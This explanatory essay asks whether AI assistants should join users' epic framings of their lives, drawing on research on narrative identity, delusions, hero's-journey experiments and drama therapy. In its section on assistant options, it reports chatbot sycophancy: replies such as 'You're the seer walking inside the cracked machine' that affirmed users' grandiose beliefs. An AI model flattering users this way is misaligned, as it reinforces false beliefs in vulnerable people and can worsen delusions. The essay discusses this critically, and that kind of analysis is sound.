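# Should AI assistants play along when users frame their lives as an epic story?

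## What it means to frame a life as an epic and to play along

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which converse in ordinary language, for office work and homework, and also to talk about themselves. ChatGPT alone received 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, according to *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026). The paper cites usage figures that combine personal reflection and role-play in one category, "self-expression".

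In epic framing, a user describes their own life as a heroic story, with a quest, enemies, allies and a destiny. An assistant plays along when it answers from inside that story, as a character or narrator, without saying that it is a story. Many users want this. A few have come to believe the story, and the assistant usually has little besides their typed words to judge by.

### Mara

Mara, an invented user, is about to start work as a nurse on a hospital night ward. The evening before her first shift, she tells an assistant that she is "the last Warden, carrying the flame to the Citadel".

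Suppose she is speaking in metaphor. The Citadel is the hospital, and the flame is a way of looking after people that she learned from her grandmother, also a nurse. She is the "last" Warden because her two closest friends on the course dropped out. If anyone asked what she meant, she would say plainly that she is nervous and a bit proud.

Or suppose Mara is playing a game. Last week she asked the assistant to run a fantasy saga with her about a ruined order of Wardens and a besieged Citadel, and she based the map on the hospital's floor plan. Her line is a move in that game, and she wants the narrator to tell her what is waiting at the gate. At eleven she will close the chat and iron her uniform.

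Or she believes the story is true. She thinks that the order of Wardens existed, that the others are dead, that the hospital hired her because somebody there recognised what she carries, and that nursing is her cover. When the ward manager emails to ask for her vaccination record, she reads the email as a coded warning.

The user's sentence is the same in all three cases. If the assistant replies, "The flame chose you, Warden. They will know you at the gate," then, depending on the case, it has encouraged a nervous nurse, moved a game along, or told a woman who is losing track of what is real that somebody else can see the flame too.

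### The fictional frame

Philosophers ran into the same difficulty with books. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) explains that no feature of style or syntax seems to separate fiction from non-fiction, because any proposed feature is mimicked by some works of the other kind. John Searle therefore looked to the author's intentions and argued that a novelist pretends to assert things, without trying to deceive. Kendall Walton looked to the audience. When children agree that tree stumps count as bears, the stumps become props in a game of make-believe, and on Walton's view a text is fiction if its function is to be a similar prop, prompting readers to imagine that what it says is true. On either account, a reader could not tell from Mara's sentence alone whether it is fiction.

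A fictional frame is the shared understanding that what is said belongs to a story and is not a claim about the real world. When Mara is playing, she and the assistant both treat the Citadel as make-believe. If she believes the Citadel is real, they no longer share that understanding, and the assistant may go on writing what would count as fiction in a game while she takes it as fact.

Metaphor is a slightly odd case because the speaker is still asserting something about the world. The same encyclopedia entry points out that a newspaper column full of irony is still non-fiction, and something similar holds for the Mara who speaks in metaphor. She is saying that the job matters to her and frightens her, so a narrator who answers by describing the monsters at the gate has missed what she said.

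The anthropologist Gregory Bateson argued that two parties set up a frame by exchanging signals about how to take their other messages. In January 1952, he watched two young monkeys play at fighting at a zoo in San Francisco. It was clear to him that neither took it for combat, so he reasoned that they must be exchanging some signal that meant "This is play." A playful nip then stands for a bite without meaning what a bite would mean. His essay on the idea, from the mid-1950s, appears in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (Bateson, 1972).

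Such frames break easily. Bateson's example is a peace-making ceremony in the Andaman Islands in which each side may freely strike the other. If somebody mistakes a ritual blow for a real one, the ceremony turns into a battle. He also described games, such as hazing, that are built around uncertainty about whether they are play. A saga that uses the floor plan of Mara's real workplace has already moved a little toward that uncertainty.

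Strong feeling is a poor guide to whether someone is still playing. Bateson observed that a cinema-goer flinches in real terror from a spear that seems to fly out of a 3D screen. In the same way, the Mara who plays may cry when the Citadel falls and still be playing. The Mara who believes has lost the "as if", so she tells the fantasy, and acts on it, as though it were a direct report. Bateson offered this as an account of schizophrenia. It shouldn't be read as current psychiatry, but it describes the difference between these two women well.

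### Why ordinary life stories are not delusions

Healthy people mostly don't describe their lives as lists of facts, so users can't easily be sorted by whether they tell their lives as stories. Psychologists use the term narrative identity for the evolving story a person tells about their own life, which gives that life unity and purpose. The review article *Narrative Identity* describes the story as combining a reconstructed past with an imagined future. In *The Episodic Man*, the psychologist Dan McAdams (2021) writes that adults are both the protagonist and the author of this story, and that they draw its images and plots from their culture. In an earlier statement of the theory, McAdams wrote that life stories start from autobiographical facts and go considerably beyond them. A nurse who casts herself as a Warden is doing a more colourful version of something nearly everybody does, and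 psychologists have even run experiments in which people retell their lives as a hero's journey.

People tell their stories, watch how listeners react, revise the stories, and tell them again. McAdams describes narrative identity as growing out of this process. The research concerns human listeners, but if Mara tells an assistant about the flame every night, its reactions presumably shape her revisions too.

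### Delusion and its neighbours

The DSM-5-TR, the American diagnostic manual of mental disorders, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". A grandiose delusion concerns the person's own special powers, identity or mission. *I was trying to save the world* (Solomonova, Lindahl and colleagues, 2025) lists grandiose delusions among the most common kinds across cultures, along with delusions of persecution and delusions of reference, in which a person reads private messages into ordinary events, as Mara does with the email.

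An older, longer definition of delusion is useful for borderline cases. *The epistemic innocence of motivated delusions* quotes it in full, and *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* attributes it to the DSM-5. Under this definition, a delusion is a false belief based on a wrong inference about external reality. It must also be a belief that other members of the person's culture do not ordinarily accept, so an article of religious faith does not qualify. A value judgment counts only when it is so extreme "as to defy credibility".

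Both definitions depend on what happens when evidence arrives, not on how grand the words are. On Monday, nobody at the hospital greets Mara as a Warden; they give her a locker and show her a fire-safety video. If she believes the story, she may decide that they are hiding what they know or testing her. *Do delusions have and give meaning?* quotes a real account that follows the same pattern. The writer, Meijer, once stayed awake all night to fight the devil by sending out thoughts of love and peace, and at sunrise believed the challenge was over. Meijer then believed that a representative of Mars was angry because the devil had been supplying Mars with energy, and that she wanted to kill.

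Metaphor is the easiest thing to distinguish from this, at least for anyone who can ask Mara, because if she is speaking metaphorically, she has no beliefs about Wardens.

Religious belief takes more care. Suppose Mara says that God called her to nursing. Many people around her may share her faith, and nobody can check the claim. The Johns Hopkins Guides' *Delusions* warns clinicians against classing such beliefs as delusions without careful consideration. But religious language doesn't rule out delusion either. In a literature review that Solomonova and colleagues cite, 27 studies identified religion as a risk factor for delusions and hallucinations, and 20 identified it as protective. The psychiatrist Andrew Sims suggested looking at the rest of the person's condition and at what happens afterwards. *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs* reports his argument that a psychotic person's behaviour and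 goals after a religious experience follow the course of an illness, while another believer's life grows richer.

Buddhist writers worried about grandiosity long before psychiatry existed. The *Śūraṅgama Sūtra*, an eighth-century text that Solomonova and colleagues discuss, lists 50 "demonic states" that can arise in meditation, many of which resemble grandiosity. According to one passage, a state of dread is harmless if the practitioner knows its cause but ruinous if they mistake it for holiness.

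Ambition differs from delusion mainly in the kind of claim the person makes. Someone who says "I am going to run this hospital one day" is making a somewhat self-regarding prediction, which no evidence can contradict yet. "The board has secretly appointed me already" is a factual claim that somebody could check.

An overvalued idea is harder to separate. The German psychiatrist Carl Wernicke introduced the term in the late nineteenth century for a belief that comes to dominate a person's life but still makes sense given their character and values. Mara would have an overvalued idea if, over several months, she became convinced that only she keeps the ward safe, stayed on after every shift, stopped seeing her friends, and felt hurt when colleagues disagreed. *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs* (Kristinsdottir, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual contrasts with delusions.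 Overvalued ideas grow gradually, while delusions usually start suddenly. People hold overvalued ideas with less conviction than delusions, and they care a good deal what others think, whereas people with delusions are more often indifferent.

These are tendencies, and the diagnostic manuals define an overvalued idea differently. In the DSM-5, it is one that the person's culture does not accept. In the World Health Organization's ICD-11, it can be quite conventional, such as a political opinion, if the person holds it so intensely that it disrupts their life. Clinicians also used to rely on the rule that a belief shared with others is generally not a delusion, but Kristinsdottir and colleagues think the internet has made that rule much harder to apply, because large online groups now form around eccentric ideas.

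Odd beliefs are also common. Solomonova and colleagues report estimates of delusional ideation from 10 to 30% among people with no psychiatric diagnosis, and recent theories place it on a continuum from mild to severe. According to a DSM-5 passage reproduced by Improving MI Practices, it is sometimes difficult to distinguish a delusion from a strongly held idea. This is harder for an assistant reading typed text than for a psychiatrist who meets the person, and it would be unreasonable to ask the assistant for a diagnosis. It only needs to know whether Mara is still treating the Warden as part of a story.

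### What an assistant can do

Faced with Mara's sentence, an assistant has roughly four options.

- It can join the story. "The gate opens, Warden, and the whole garrison turns to look at the flame." This is playing along.
- It can use the story's imagery while talking about real events. "First night at the Citadel, then. Who else is on shift with you, and have you worked out where to park?"
- It can ask what she means. "Is the Citadel your new hospital, or are we writing something together?"
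- It can step out of the story, which means speaking as the assistant, outside the fiction, about what is real or about the conversation. "I'm an AI, and I have no reason to think the Wardens exist. Have you been sleeping?"

A real reply can combine these, and a long conversation may pass through all of them.

Playing along is easy to confuse with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, praise or mirror the user even when that makes its responses less accurate. Tong and colleagues trace sycophancy to training that rewards models for responses people like. In a game, an assistant can say "the flame chose you" without being inaccurate, because nobody is claiming anything about the world. If it says this to a woman who believes in the flame, it is agreeing with a falsehood about who she is. An assistant can also be sycophantic without any story, for example by promising the nervous Mara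 that she will be a brilliant nurse when it knows nothing about her nursing.

Some reported cases uncomfortably resemble the Warden. A chatbot told one user, "You're the seer walking inside the cracked machine", and another user received the title "spark bearer" for bringing an AI persona called Lumina to life. Tong and colleagues take both examples from a compilation that drew on press reports. Their evidence as a whole is thin, as they acknowledge, and consists of media accounts, court documents and that compilation. They use the phrase "AI-induced psychosis" without claiming that chatbots cause psychosis, and they say that existing reports don't allow them to distinguish people who were already ill from people whose overvalued ideas a chatbot reinforced.

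A study in *JAMA Psychiatry* looked for AI-related psychosis in the hospital records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. It was rare overall and most common among patients in a first episode of psychosis, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Probably few of the users who call themselves Wardens mean it literally, but their number can't be estimated from data on patients.

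### The question

Joining a user's story can serve them, or it can confirm a false picture of who they are. The effect can differ between two users who type the same words, and it can change for the same user within a few days.

The assistant has to weigh several goods. One is meaning, since the Warden may be what gets Mara to work at the hospital. Another is creative freedom, because she set up the saga and is entitled to enjoy it without an interruption every few lines. Autonomy covers her right to describe her own life in terms she chooses, even if others find them strange. Honesty concerns what the assistant leads her to believe about the Wardens and about itself. Safety matters for both Mara and her patients, whose care depends on her state of mind when she arrives for the night shift.

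## What a heroic life story does for the person who tells it

The kind of life story people tell is correlated with their well-being. Mature adults who care a lot about helping the next generation tend to tell stories of growth and redemption, in which hardship leads to something better. Depressed or traumatised people more often tell stories that stall, decline or break off. Rogers, Chicas and colleagues (2023) review this research in *Seeing Your Life Story as a Hero's Journey Increases Meaning in Life* and ask which causes which. People with good lives may have happier events to recount, or telling a particular kind of story may make a life feel more meaningful.

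McAdams, one of their co-authors, has a theory of narrative identity that makes the second possibility plausible. If people write their own life stories with plots borrowed from their culture, a different plot could change what the same events mean to them. Psychologists call stories that a whole culture shares "master narratives". Someone who fits their life to one of these gives it a place in a story other people recognise, and gets a ready-made account of why the painful parts were worth it. A soldier can connect a trauma with patriotism, and a scientist can connect years of criticism and rejection with the search for truth.

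### The hero's journey in seven elements

For their master narrative, Rogers and colleagues chose the hero's journey, which the mythologist Joseph Campbell described in 1949. A hero leaves home, overcomes trials with the help of others, and returns changed, to the benefit of the community. Campbell divided the journey into 17 steps, some of which are hard to find in an ordinary life. For example, the supplement to *Seeing your life story as a Hero's Journey increases meaning in life* summarises one step as the hero becoming king and ruling a formerly oppressed people.

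Rogers and colleagues condensed the 17 steps into seven elements and turned each element into a writing prompt. The right-hand column below gives invented answers for the Mara who speaks in metaphor.

| Element | What the prompt asks about | What Mara might write |
|---|---|---|
| Protagonist | Identity, personality and core values | I stay calm when other people panic |
| Shift | The change or new experience that started the journey | Leaving home to train as a nurse |
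| Quest | The overall goal | To look after people the way my grandmother did |
| Challenge | Obstacles, rivals or bad events | My two closest friends dropped out |
| Allies | Who helped | My grandmother, and one very patient tutor |
| Transformation | How the person grew | I ask for help sooner than I used to |
| Legacy | What the journey has left behind | My cousin wants to be a nurse now |

The last prompt asks people to review their answers and describe how they might see themselves as a hero on an epic journey. Every answer in Mara's column could be true, and she can complete the exercise without believing in Wardens.

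The researchers also wrote a questionnaire, the Hero's Journey Scale, with three statements for each element. People rate how much they agree with statements such as "I am a hero on a journey", "I have had to overcome obstacles" and "I am supported by others". Someone could score fairly high without ever thinking of themselves as a hero.

In a nationally representative sample of 592 Americans, scores on this scale correlated strongly with meaning in life, with a standardised coefficient of 0.74. Some of that correlation probably comes from overlap between the questionnaires. The scale includes the statement "My life has a clear objective", and the meaning questionnaire includes one about having life goals that keep the person going. Rogers and colleagues could distinguish the two questionnaires statistically. When they controlled for nine related measures, such as grit and autonomy, the scale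 still predicted meaning, but the coefficient fell to 0.42. People with higher scores also believed more in the paranormal, which the researchers hadn't predicted and put down to strong imagination.

Ratings by outsiders are a better test because they don't rely on the same person filling in both questionnaires. The researchers had 414 people record their life stories, in about three minutes on average, and trained coders judged how closely each recording resembled a hero's journey. People with more heroic recordings rated their lives as more meaningful and satisfying. The team found a similar pattern in 60 long interviews with people in their mid-fifties from the Chicago area, although the coders agreed only modestly in their ratings of those interviews.

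### Retelling a life as a quest

None of this shows that the story has any effect, so Rogers and colleagues ran experiments that randomly assigned people to answer the hero's-journey prompts or do a control task. The control group wrote about neutral features of their lives, such as two noticeable items in their house.

In the first experiment, 240 people wrote their life story, did one of the two tasks two days later, and then wrote their story again. Coders found the second stories somewhat more like a hero's journey (by 0.29 standard deviations) if the writer had answered the prompts. The difference was larger, at 0.57 standard deviations, when the writers rated their own lives on the scale. A second experiment, with 381 people, measured meaning in life directly. People who had answered the prompts averaged 5.14, against 4.83 in the control group, a difference of about a fifth of a standard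 deviation. The exercise worked about as well for people who started with little sense of meaning as for others.

These effects are small, and part of them may come from the study's set-up. People who have just written about how they are heroes on an epic journey can guess which answers the researchers hope for. The comparison task, a list of household items, is also duller than almost any reflection on one's life.

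The sixth study addresses some of this. It split the exercise into two ingredients, the seven elements and the heroic frame, and gave 449 people both, one or neither. People who got only the elements answered the seven prompts in random order, after being told that these were unconnected questions from a test database. They then estimated the reading level of the text instead of describing themselves as heroes. People who got only the frame described an episode of themselves as an "epic hero" eight times. The average ratings of meaning in life were as follows.

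| | With the seven elements | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| **With the heroic frame** | 5.73 | 5.49 |
| **Without it** | 5.46 | 5.20 |

Each ingredient alone raised the average by roughly a quarter of a point, and both together raised it by about the sum of those gains. Rogers and colleagues conclude that the complete hero's journey is what matters, because only the full exercise differed significantly from the control task. That seems too strong, since the full exercise was not significantly better than either half of it, and the statistical test showed no sign that the ingredients do more in combination than separately. The results fit just as well with a simpler explanation, in which thinking about one's goals, obstacles and helpers does some good and thinking of oneself as heroic does some more.

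If the plainer reading is right, an assistant could give Mara about half of the benefit by asking who helped her through the course, without mentioning a flame.

### Feeling able to cope

In the summer of 2020, 267 people wrote about their most important personal problem, which for most was about work. The next day they did either the hero's-journey exercise or the control task, then returned to the problem. Those who had retold their lives as a hero's journey reported seeing the problem more positively and coping with it more resiliently (5.60 against 5.22).

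They also wrote down their plans for dealing with the problem over the following month. Two coders rated these plans for resilient coping, such as actively looking for solutions, and the groups scored almost the same (3.46 and 3.40). Rogers and colleagues did find an indirect effect, in that the exercise made people see themselves more as heroes, and people who saw themselves that way wrote slightly better plans. But on average, the exercise made people feel more capable without improving their plans. Feeling more capable might be most of what Mara needs on the evening before her first shift, but it would be less useful to someone whose problem is a debt.

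The researchers measured the effects within minutes of the exercise, so nobody knows how long they last. The researchers suggest that a new life story may hold up better when other people support it. All the participants were American, and McAdams has argued that the taste for redemption stories may be particularly American, or at least Western. The experiments also didn't compare the heroic plot with another, such as tragedy. Rogers and colleagues warn that casting oneself as a righteous hero might increase narcissistic behaviour or "a commitment to misguided causes", but they did not test this.

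### Finding patterns

One more experiment bears directly on the version of Mara who reads a coded warning in an email. Rogers and colleagues tested whether the hero's-journey exercise makes people see more meaning in things that have nothing to do with their lives. After the exercise or a control task, 275 people copied out strings of letters, such as XMXRTVTM, that followed rules nobody mentioned. They then looked at 30 new strings, half of which followed the same rules, and marked the ones they thought fit the pattern.

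People who had retold their lives as a hero's journey marked an average of 12.33 strings, about 11% more than the control group's 11.07. But they were no more accurate. Their right marks minus wrong marks averaged 3.58, compared with 3.46 for the control group, a difference well within chance. These averages imply that about 0.7 of the 1.26 extra marks were right and 0.6 were wrong, so people would have done about as well by marking a few more strings at random.

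The evidence for this finding is weaker than its reported p-value of 0.002 suggests. The researchers used Poisson regression, a method for analysing counts that assumes the variance is about equal to the mean. In these data the variance was around three times the mean, which makes the result look more certain than it is. An ordinary comparison of the two averages, assuming groups of about equal size, gives a p-value of around 0.08. People's scores on the Hero's Journey Scale also did not explain the difference, although the researchers had expected them to.

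If the effect is real, a heroic frame makes things feel more meaningful whether or not they contain a pattern. Rogers and colleagues don't see this as a problem. They argue that events in real life seldom have a "true" meaning, that the search for meaning is subjective, and that people do better if they can find meaning in any circumstances.

This reply is good for some events but bad for others. If Mara decides that her friends' leaving taught her to rely on herself, there is no hidden rule to check her against, and the thought may help her. The ward manager, however, emailed her about her vaccination record because of paperwork. An event can reasonably mean several things for a person's life, but a question about what someone else meant usually has one right answer, and a person who has become readier to see patterns may miss it. Seeing a pattern in a few extra letter strings is far from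 having a delusion, but the experiment does suggest that an increased sense of meaning is no evidence that somebody has understood anything better.

### The same meaning, from a delusion

Patients with grandiose delusions describe many of the same benefits. Louise Isham, a clinical psychologist at the University of Oxford, began studying these delusions with Daniel Freeman and other colleagues by interviewing 15 patients at length. Each patient had a grandiose delusion or had recovered from one (Isham, Griffith and colleagues, 2019, *Understanding, treating, and renaming grandiose delusions*). Kit believed he was Jesus, Brian that he was Albert Einstein reincarnated, and Mark that he was working undercover for the security services (the names are pseudonyms).

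All of them found their belief highly meaningful. Mark felt useful to society and always had something to think about, whereas before he had sat bored in his flat, drinking. Others felt part of a team, could make sense of what they had suffered, or looked forward to a marriage in the next world. Bob, who had hated who he was, thought he could become the next Messiah. He avoided any information that might count against this because, he said, "I didn't want it to be false".

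Few of the patients were arrogant about it. Mandy, who believed she was a goddess and the daughter of God, insisted that everyone should be treated the same. Isham and colleagues therefore propose the name "delusions of exceptionality" instead. An assistant that listens for boasting would probably miss many of these people.

The team then turned the interviews into questionnaires. In *The meaning in grandiose delusions* (Isham, Loe and colleagues, 2022), 348 patients with psychosis who scored high on grandiosity rated what their belief did for them. Their answers fell into three groups: the belief helped life make sense (coherence), gave them a direction (purpose), and made life feel worthwhile (significance). These are also the three components of meaning in life that Rogers and colleagues measured in their national sample, so a delusion can provide the same kinds of meaning as a healthy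 life story.

78% of the patients agreed at least moderately that their grandiose belief made their life meaningful, and 69% that it gave them a reason to live. The meaning they found in the belief accounted for 53.5% of the variation in how grandiose they were and 27.4% of the variation in how firmly they held it. Those who held it firmly were especially likely to say that it helped them make sense of things.

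These figures come from a single round of questionnaires, so they can't establish that meaning sustains a delusion. The questions also asked what people got from "knowing" that they had their abilities or mission, and someone who is only half convinced will naturally get less from it. Bob's account is more persuasive because he described avoiding evidence because he wanted the fantasy to continue.

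How much better the Warden makes Mara feel is thus no guide to whether she believes in the Warden.

### What it costs

When the interviewer asked Kit to tell the story of being Jesus, he answered, "it's ten years of being sad". He once went to evensong, where the whole congregation was singing to Jesus and nobody spoke to him. He said he had planned to kill himself one New Year's Eve, partly because of a break-up and partly because people had ignored him for so long.

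Every patient in Isham and colleagues' interviews described harm or a near miss. Sophie stepped off high objects expecting to fly, and tried to walk on water where it would have been hard to get out. Brian climbed a lamp post on a bridge, above electric wires, because he wanted to see the horizon. Polly went home with an elderly stranger she believed was God. Some of the harm affected other people. Sarah's nights were full of visions of heaven, so she went to bed at about seven and didn't know what time her teenage daughter was coming in.

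Losing the belief could also hurt. Max had thought he was in the SAS, the British special forces, and became depressed when he realised he wasn't. He said that "you go from really important to really unimportant", rather than back to where you were before.

The larger survey, *The Difficulties of Grandiose Delusions* (Isham, Loe and colleagues, 2023), found that such harm is common. Of the patients with grandiose delusions, 77.9% reported at least one kind of harm in the previous six months. Emotional distress (59%) and social difficulties (53%) were the most frequent, while 25% reported physical harm and 28% thought they had harmed or upset somebody else. Just over half had at some point wanted help. Patients who had come to harm were more likely to want it, but those with stronger delusions were neither more nor less likely to.

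### What keeps it going

From the interviews, Isham and colleagues listed six things that may keep a grandiose delusion going. One is the meaning the belief has for the patient. Unusual experiences such as voices can seem to confirm the belief, and the elevated mood of mania can strengthen it. Patients also spend a lot of time thinking about the belief and elaborating it, which may make it more vivid and convincing. *Daydreaming and grandiose delusions* builds on this idea by investigating daydreaming as a possible driver.

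Biased reasoning is the fifth item on the list. Stephen noticed people staring at him and concluded that he was "something powerful". Mildred said she would have taken any denial of her mission as a test and a sign that she was on the right path. When people called Bob psychotic, he moved further away from them. But evidence did sometimes weaken these beliefs. Max expected the police to raid the place where he was staying and get him out, and when they didn't come, he felt "a bit less convinced".

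The sixth item is acting the part, which Isham and colleagues call immersion behaviour. It includes anything a person does to live out the belief. Sophie went round libraries blessing them, and Max patrolled the town. Bob shut himself away with online videos and articles that fitted his ideas. The researchers suspect that such acts strengthen the delusion because people remember what they did better than what they only imagined. Withdrawing into the belief also keeps them from anyone or anything that might contradict it.

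The 2023 survey asked 361 patients about 22 of these behaviours. Nearly all had engaged in at least one in the past month, and the average was eight.

| Behaviour in the past month | Patients reporting it |
|---|---|
| Acted on the special role or abilities in private | 63% |
| Withdrew from others to explore or immerse themselves in it | 54% |
| Looked for information related to it | 53% |
| Spent a lot of money on an important project or cause | 39% |
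| Kept records or notes about it | 37% |
| Dressed to fit it | 32% |
| Went on an undercover mission | 19% |

Isham and colleagues found that patients who engaged in more of these immersion behaviours were more grandiose. The behaviours accounted for 39.5% of the variation in grandiosity, but only 13.8% of the variation in conviction. As they acknowledge, a survey at one point in time can't show which comes first. Somebody who feels sure of being a secret agent could plausibly go on more missions because of that belief, without the missions affecting the belief.

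Harm correlated much more strongly with immersion behaviour (0.54) than with grandiosity (0.18), and the link with behaviour remained when the researchers controlled for how grandiose a patient was. This may be partly because the measures overlap, since some immersion behaviours, such as trying to fly, are themselves dangerous. Still, it suggests that what a person does about being the Warden is a better warning sign than how grand the Warden is. If Mara mentions that she has spent her savings on the order or stopped answering her friends, that deserves more attention than another paragraph about the Citadel.

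The survey did not ask about chatbots, but a person could do several of the things in the table alone at a keyboard. A believer who spends hours in a saga with an assistant is acting on the role in private, has perhaps withdrawn from other people to do it, and ends up with a written record. A player may spend the same hours in the same saga, but she knows she is playing a role, a state that drama therapists call aesthetic distance.

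Isham and colleagues advise against simply trying to take the belief away. If it gives a patient purpose, removing it without replacing it may be difficult and could do harm, so they suggest helping people find similar meaning elsewhere in their lives. Patients wanted to talk about their beliefs and mostly said that mental health staff had not given them the chance. Bob thought good therapy would make a person want to be in reality, with a morning run, a good breakfast, projects to work on, skills to learn, and a place to belong.

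## How drama therapy and role-playing games keep a story apart from life

Drama therapists ask people to take on roles, sometimes heroic ones, and to leave them before going home. In a Greek group for people with addictions, a housewife from Sparta stood up trembling, raised her fist and shouted that she would not surrender, because "I am a child of Leonidas the warrior". Yotis (2002), who worked there as a therapist, describes this in *Dramatherapy Performance and Schizophrenia* as an example of myth helping someone heal.

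She was framing her life as an epic, much as Mara does. But she did so in a therapy session that would end, in front of people who knew why they were there, while Mara may be typing alone at two in the morning.

### A session from beginning to end

Drama Therapy Central's *Key Principles* describes a typical session as a warm-up, a main activity that the group also discusses, de-roling, and a closing game, ritual or song. Suppose the Mara who speaks in metaphor takes her Warden to such a session.

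The warm-up gets people moving and paying attention to one another and to the room. In *La realidad dramática y sus implicaciones terapéuticas*, Pendzik (2015) suggests therapists can also begin by talking about what the person brings from real life. That way, the therapist hears about the night ward from Mara herself before the Warden appears.

Next, Mara enters the role by naming it. Robert Landy, an American drama therapist who built a method around roles, has clients pick out one side of themselves and name it. Once Mara has named the Warden, she can say "the Warden" as well as "I", and within the fiction she is both herself and somebody else.

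The next step is to act out the story. Landy's client Ann, who had grown up with an abusive father, worked with Hansel from "Hansel and Gretel". Her group acted out the tale, and when Ann seemed unsure, Landy told her to improvise an ending. Her Hansel got up in the night and killed his father. As Hansel, she could do this without hurting anybody. Landy also has clients look for other sides of a character, and Ann found that her Hansel was also a rebel, a martyr and a lost child. Clients are presumably less likely to mistake a character with that many sides for their whole self.

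When the scene is over, the players de-role, or step out of their characters. According to Pendzik, they can put the props back, give the play a title, or talk about it as if it were a film they had seen. They can also speak of the character in the third person. Mara would go from "I carried the flame up the steps" to "she carried it up the steps", and put the rolled-up magazine she had used as the flame back on the shelf. Some therapists keep the acting to one part of the room, or agree beforehand on a word or sound that ends the pretense.

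In the reflection, Landy's clients consider how they resemble the character and how they differ. Ann noticed that Hansel buried his feelings to take care of Gretel, as she had done for her younger siblings. The question about differences matters most for keeping story and life apart, because to answer it the client has to say where the story doesn't match their life.

Therapists disagree about how much talking this requires. Pendzik reports that Landy thinks reflection can be as important as the acting, while the British drama therapist Sue Jennings thinks people can connect the drama with their lives without discussing it. Pendzik thinks the therapist must at least check that some connection has formed, because otherwise the drama may stay cut off from the person's life and not help them.

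### Too close and too far away

Landy's distancing model explains the purpose of these steps. An overdistanced person thinks about an experience without feeling much. An underdistanced person feels it too strongly to observe it. Aesthetic distance lies between the two. *Aesthetic distance* (2025), an interview study with 20 experienced therapists, describes it as the point where people think about an experience and feel it at the same time. Yotis quotes Landy's example of someone who looks in the mirror and says "I am my father" and, at the same moment, "but I am myself".

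With too much distance, Mara could summarise the fall of the Citadel and feel nothing about her night shift. With too little, she would be so absorbed in the scene on the ramparts that she wouldn't turn round when the therapist said her name. At aesthetic distance, she might sob and still notice that the session has ten minutes left.

Therapists adjust the distance through staging. A chorus that comments on the action usually increases it, as does Bertolt Brecht's technique of having actors comment on their own characters. Playing a remembered scene with its original emotion reduces the distance. These effects vary from person to person. Yotis avoided masks with patients who had schizophrenia because a mask can make one person feel safe and overwhelm another.

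If distance works similarly in writing, an assistant can adjust it too. "The Warden climbed the steps" keeps Mara further from the story than "You climb the steps", and an invented fortress keeps her further from it than one based on her hospital's floor plan.

### Dramatic reality

Susana Pendzik calls the place where all this happens "dramatic reality" and describes it as an island of imagination in the middle of ordinary life. Unlike a fantasy, which can stay in one person's head, a dramatic reality has to be visible to others. It needs at least two parties who agree to treat what they see as true for a certain time, and it collapses when they break that agreement. People can also take it apart when they have finished with it, which they can't do with most of ordinary life.

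Acting out a fantasy can weaken it. One of Pendzik's clients felt rejected and out of place, and comforted herself by imagining a "relaxed and successful" version of herself. When she played this woman in a session, she found the character flat, superficial and irritating.

Isham and colleagues suspected the opposite about grandiose delusions, that living out the belief strengthens it. Both views may be right, because Pendzik's client played a character in front of a therapist and could then stop, while Max patrolled the town because he believed he was in the SAS. Still, a single anecdote is weak evidence that playing the Warden would cure Mara of wanting to be her.

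### Acting in the story while watching it

A therapist can join the story and still keep track of what is going on. Pendzik gives the example of an eight-year-old boy who kept playing a scene in which a machine gun mowed down a row of toy soldiers one by one. The therapist watched for a while and then played one of the corpses. The corpse was shocked to find itself dead, asked whether the boy's soldier was dead too, and suggested that, since it was starving, they see what went on in the world of the dead.

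The therapist noticed that the boy was stuck and chose a line that let the story move on, without ever telling him that this was only a game. David Read Johnson, another drama therapist, thought that the ability to intervene while in role was the one skill that distinguishes drama therapists from other therapists.

Landy did something similar with a client called Derick, who told a story about a boy whose father beat him and never apologized. Derick wrote the father's apology himself, then sat in the son's chair while Landy, with his permission, played the father and spoke it. Derick could be moved by the apology, but he could hardly mistake it for one from his real father.

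This only works if therapists keep their own distance, which the therapists in *Aesthetic distance* considered an important part of treatment. Therapists can lose that distance, as the psychoanalyst Robert Lindner did when he joined a patient's imaginary universe and soon became absorbed in it himself.

Jacob Levy Moreno, the founder of psychodrama, went much further than Landy. Around the start of the Second World War, he treated a man who believed he was Adolf Hitler and that the man in Germany had stolen his name. Moreno addressed him as Mr. Hitler. For three months, two nurses played Goering and Goebbels, on stage and in everyday dealings with him, and nobody discussed the performances with him afterwards. The patient slowly became friendlier with the nurses. Eventually he shaved off his moustache, wept, and asked people to call him Karl.

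Moreno's account describes a single case, and he invented the method he used. Only the staff knew they were acting out a fiction. They could compare notes, see how the patient behaved offstage, and change their approach if he got worse. An assistant can greet Mara as the Warden, but it has no colleagues to observe her outside the conversation. Moreno's good result also doesn't settle whether it was right to deceive the patient for three months.

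### The evidence for people with psychosis

The trials provide little evidence on whether any of this helps people with psychosis. Ruddy and Dent-Brown (2007) assessed the randomised trials in *Drama therapy for schizophrenia or schizophrenia-like illnesses*, a systematic review published by Cochrane. Only five studies from 183 references qualified, with 210 participants in total, all hospital inpatients. Two studies tested psychodrama, and one each tested drama therapy, role-playing and a social drama group. Results were so poorly reported that the reviewers could use very little of the data and concluded that the benefits and harms were both unclear.

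Yotis ran a trial at a day hospital in Athens in which young adults with schizophrenia created a play and performed it for their families and friends. Compared with a matched control group, they improved on negative symptoms, such as apathy, inattention and a lack of emotional expression. Delusions are positive symptoms, and Yotis does not list them among the main gains.

More recent reviews are slightly more hopeful, but the evidence is still thin. Ciołek, Kamińska and colleagues (2022), in *Current trends in the use of psychodrama and drama therapy*, say clinical trials are relatively rare. Mazzucato, Savastano and Iudici (2026), in *Role-playing interventions in adult psychotherapy*, found 26 studies from 2015 to 2025, mostly of psychodrama in groups. The studies consistently reported improvements across a range of conditions, which the reviewers call "promising but preliminary".

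Mazzucato and colleagues also excluded role-playing games and recreational online role-play, because no therapist assigns and guides the roles. So their results aren't evidence that a saga with a chatbot is therapeutic.

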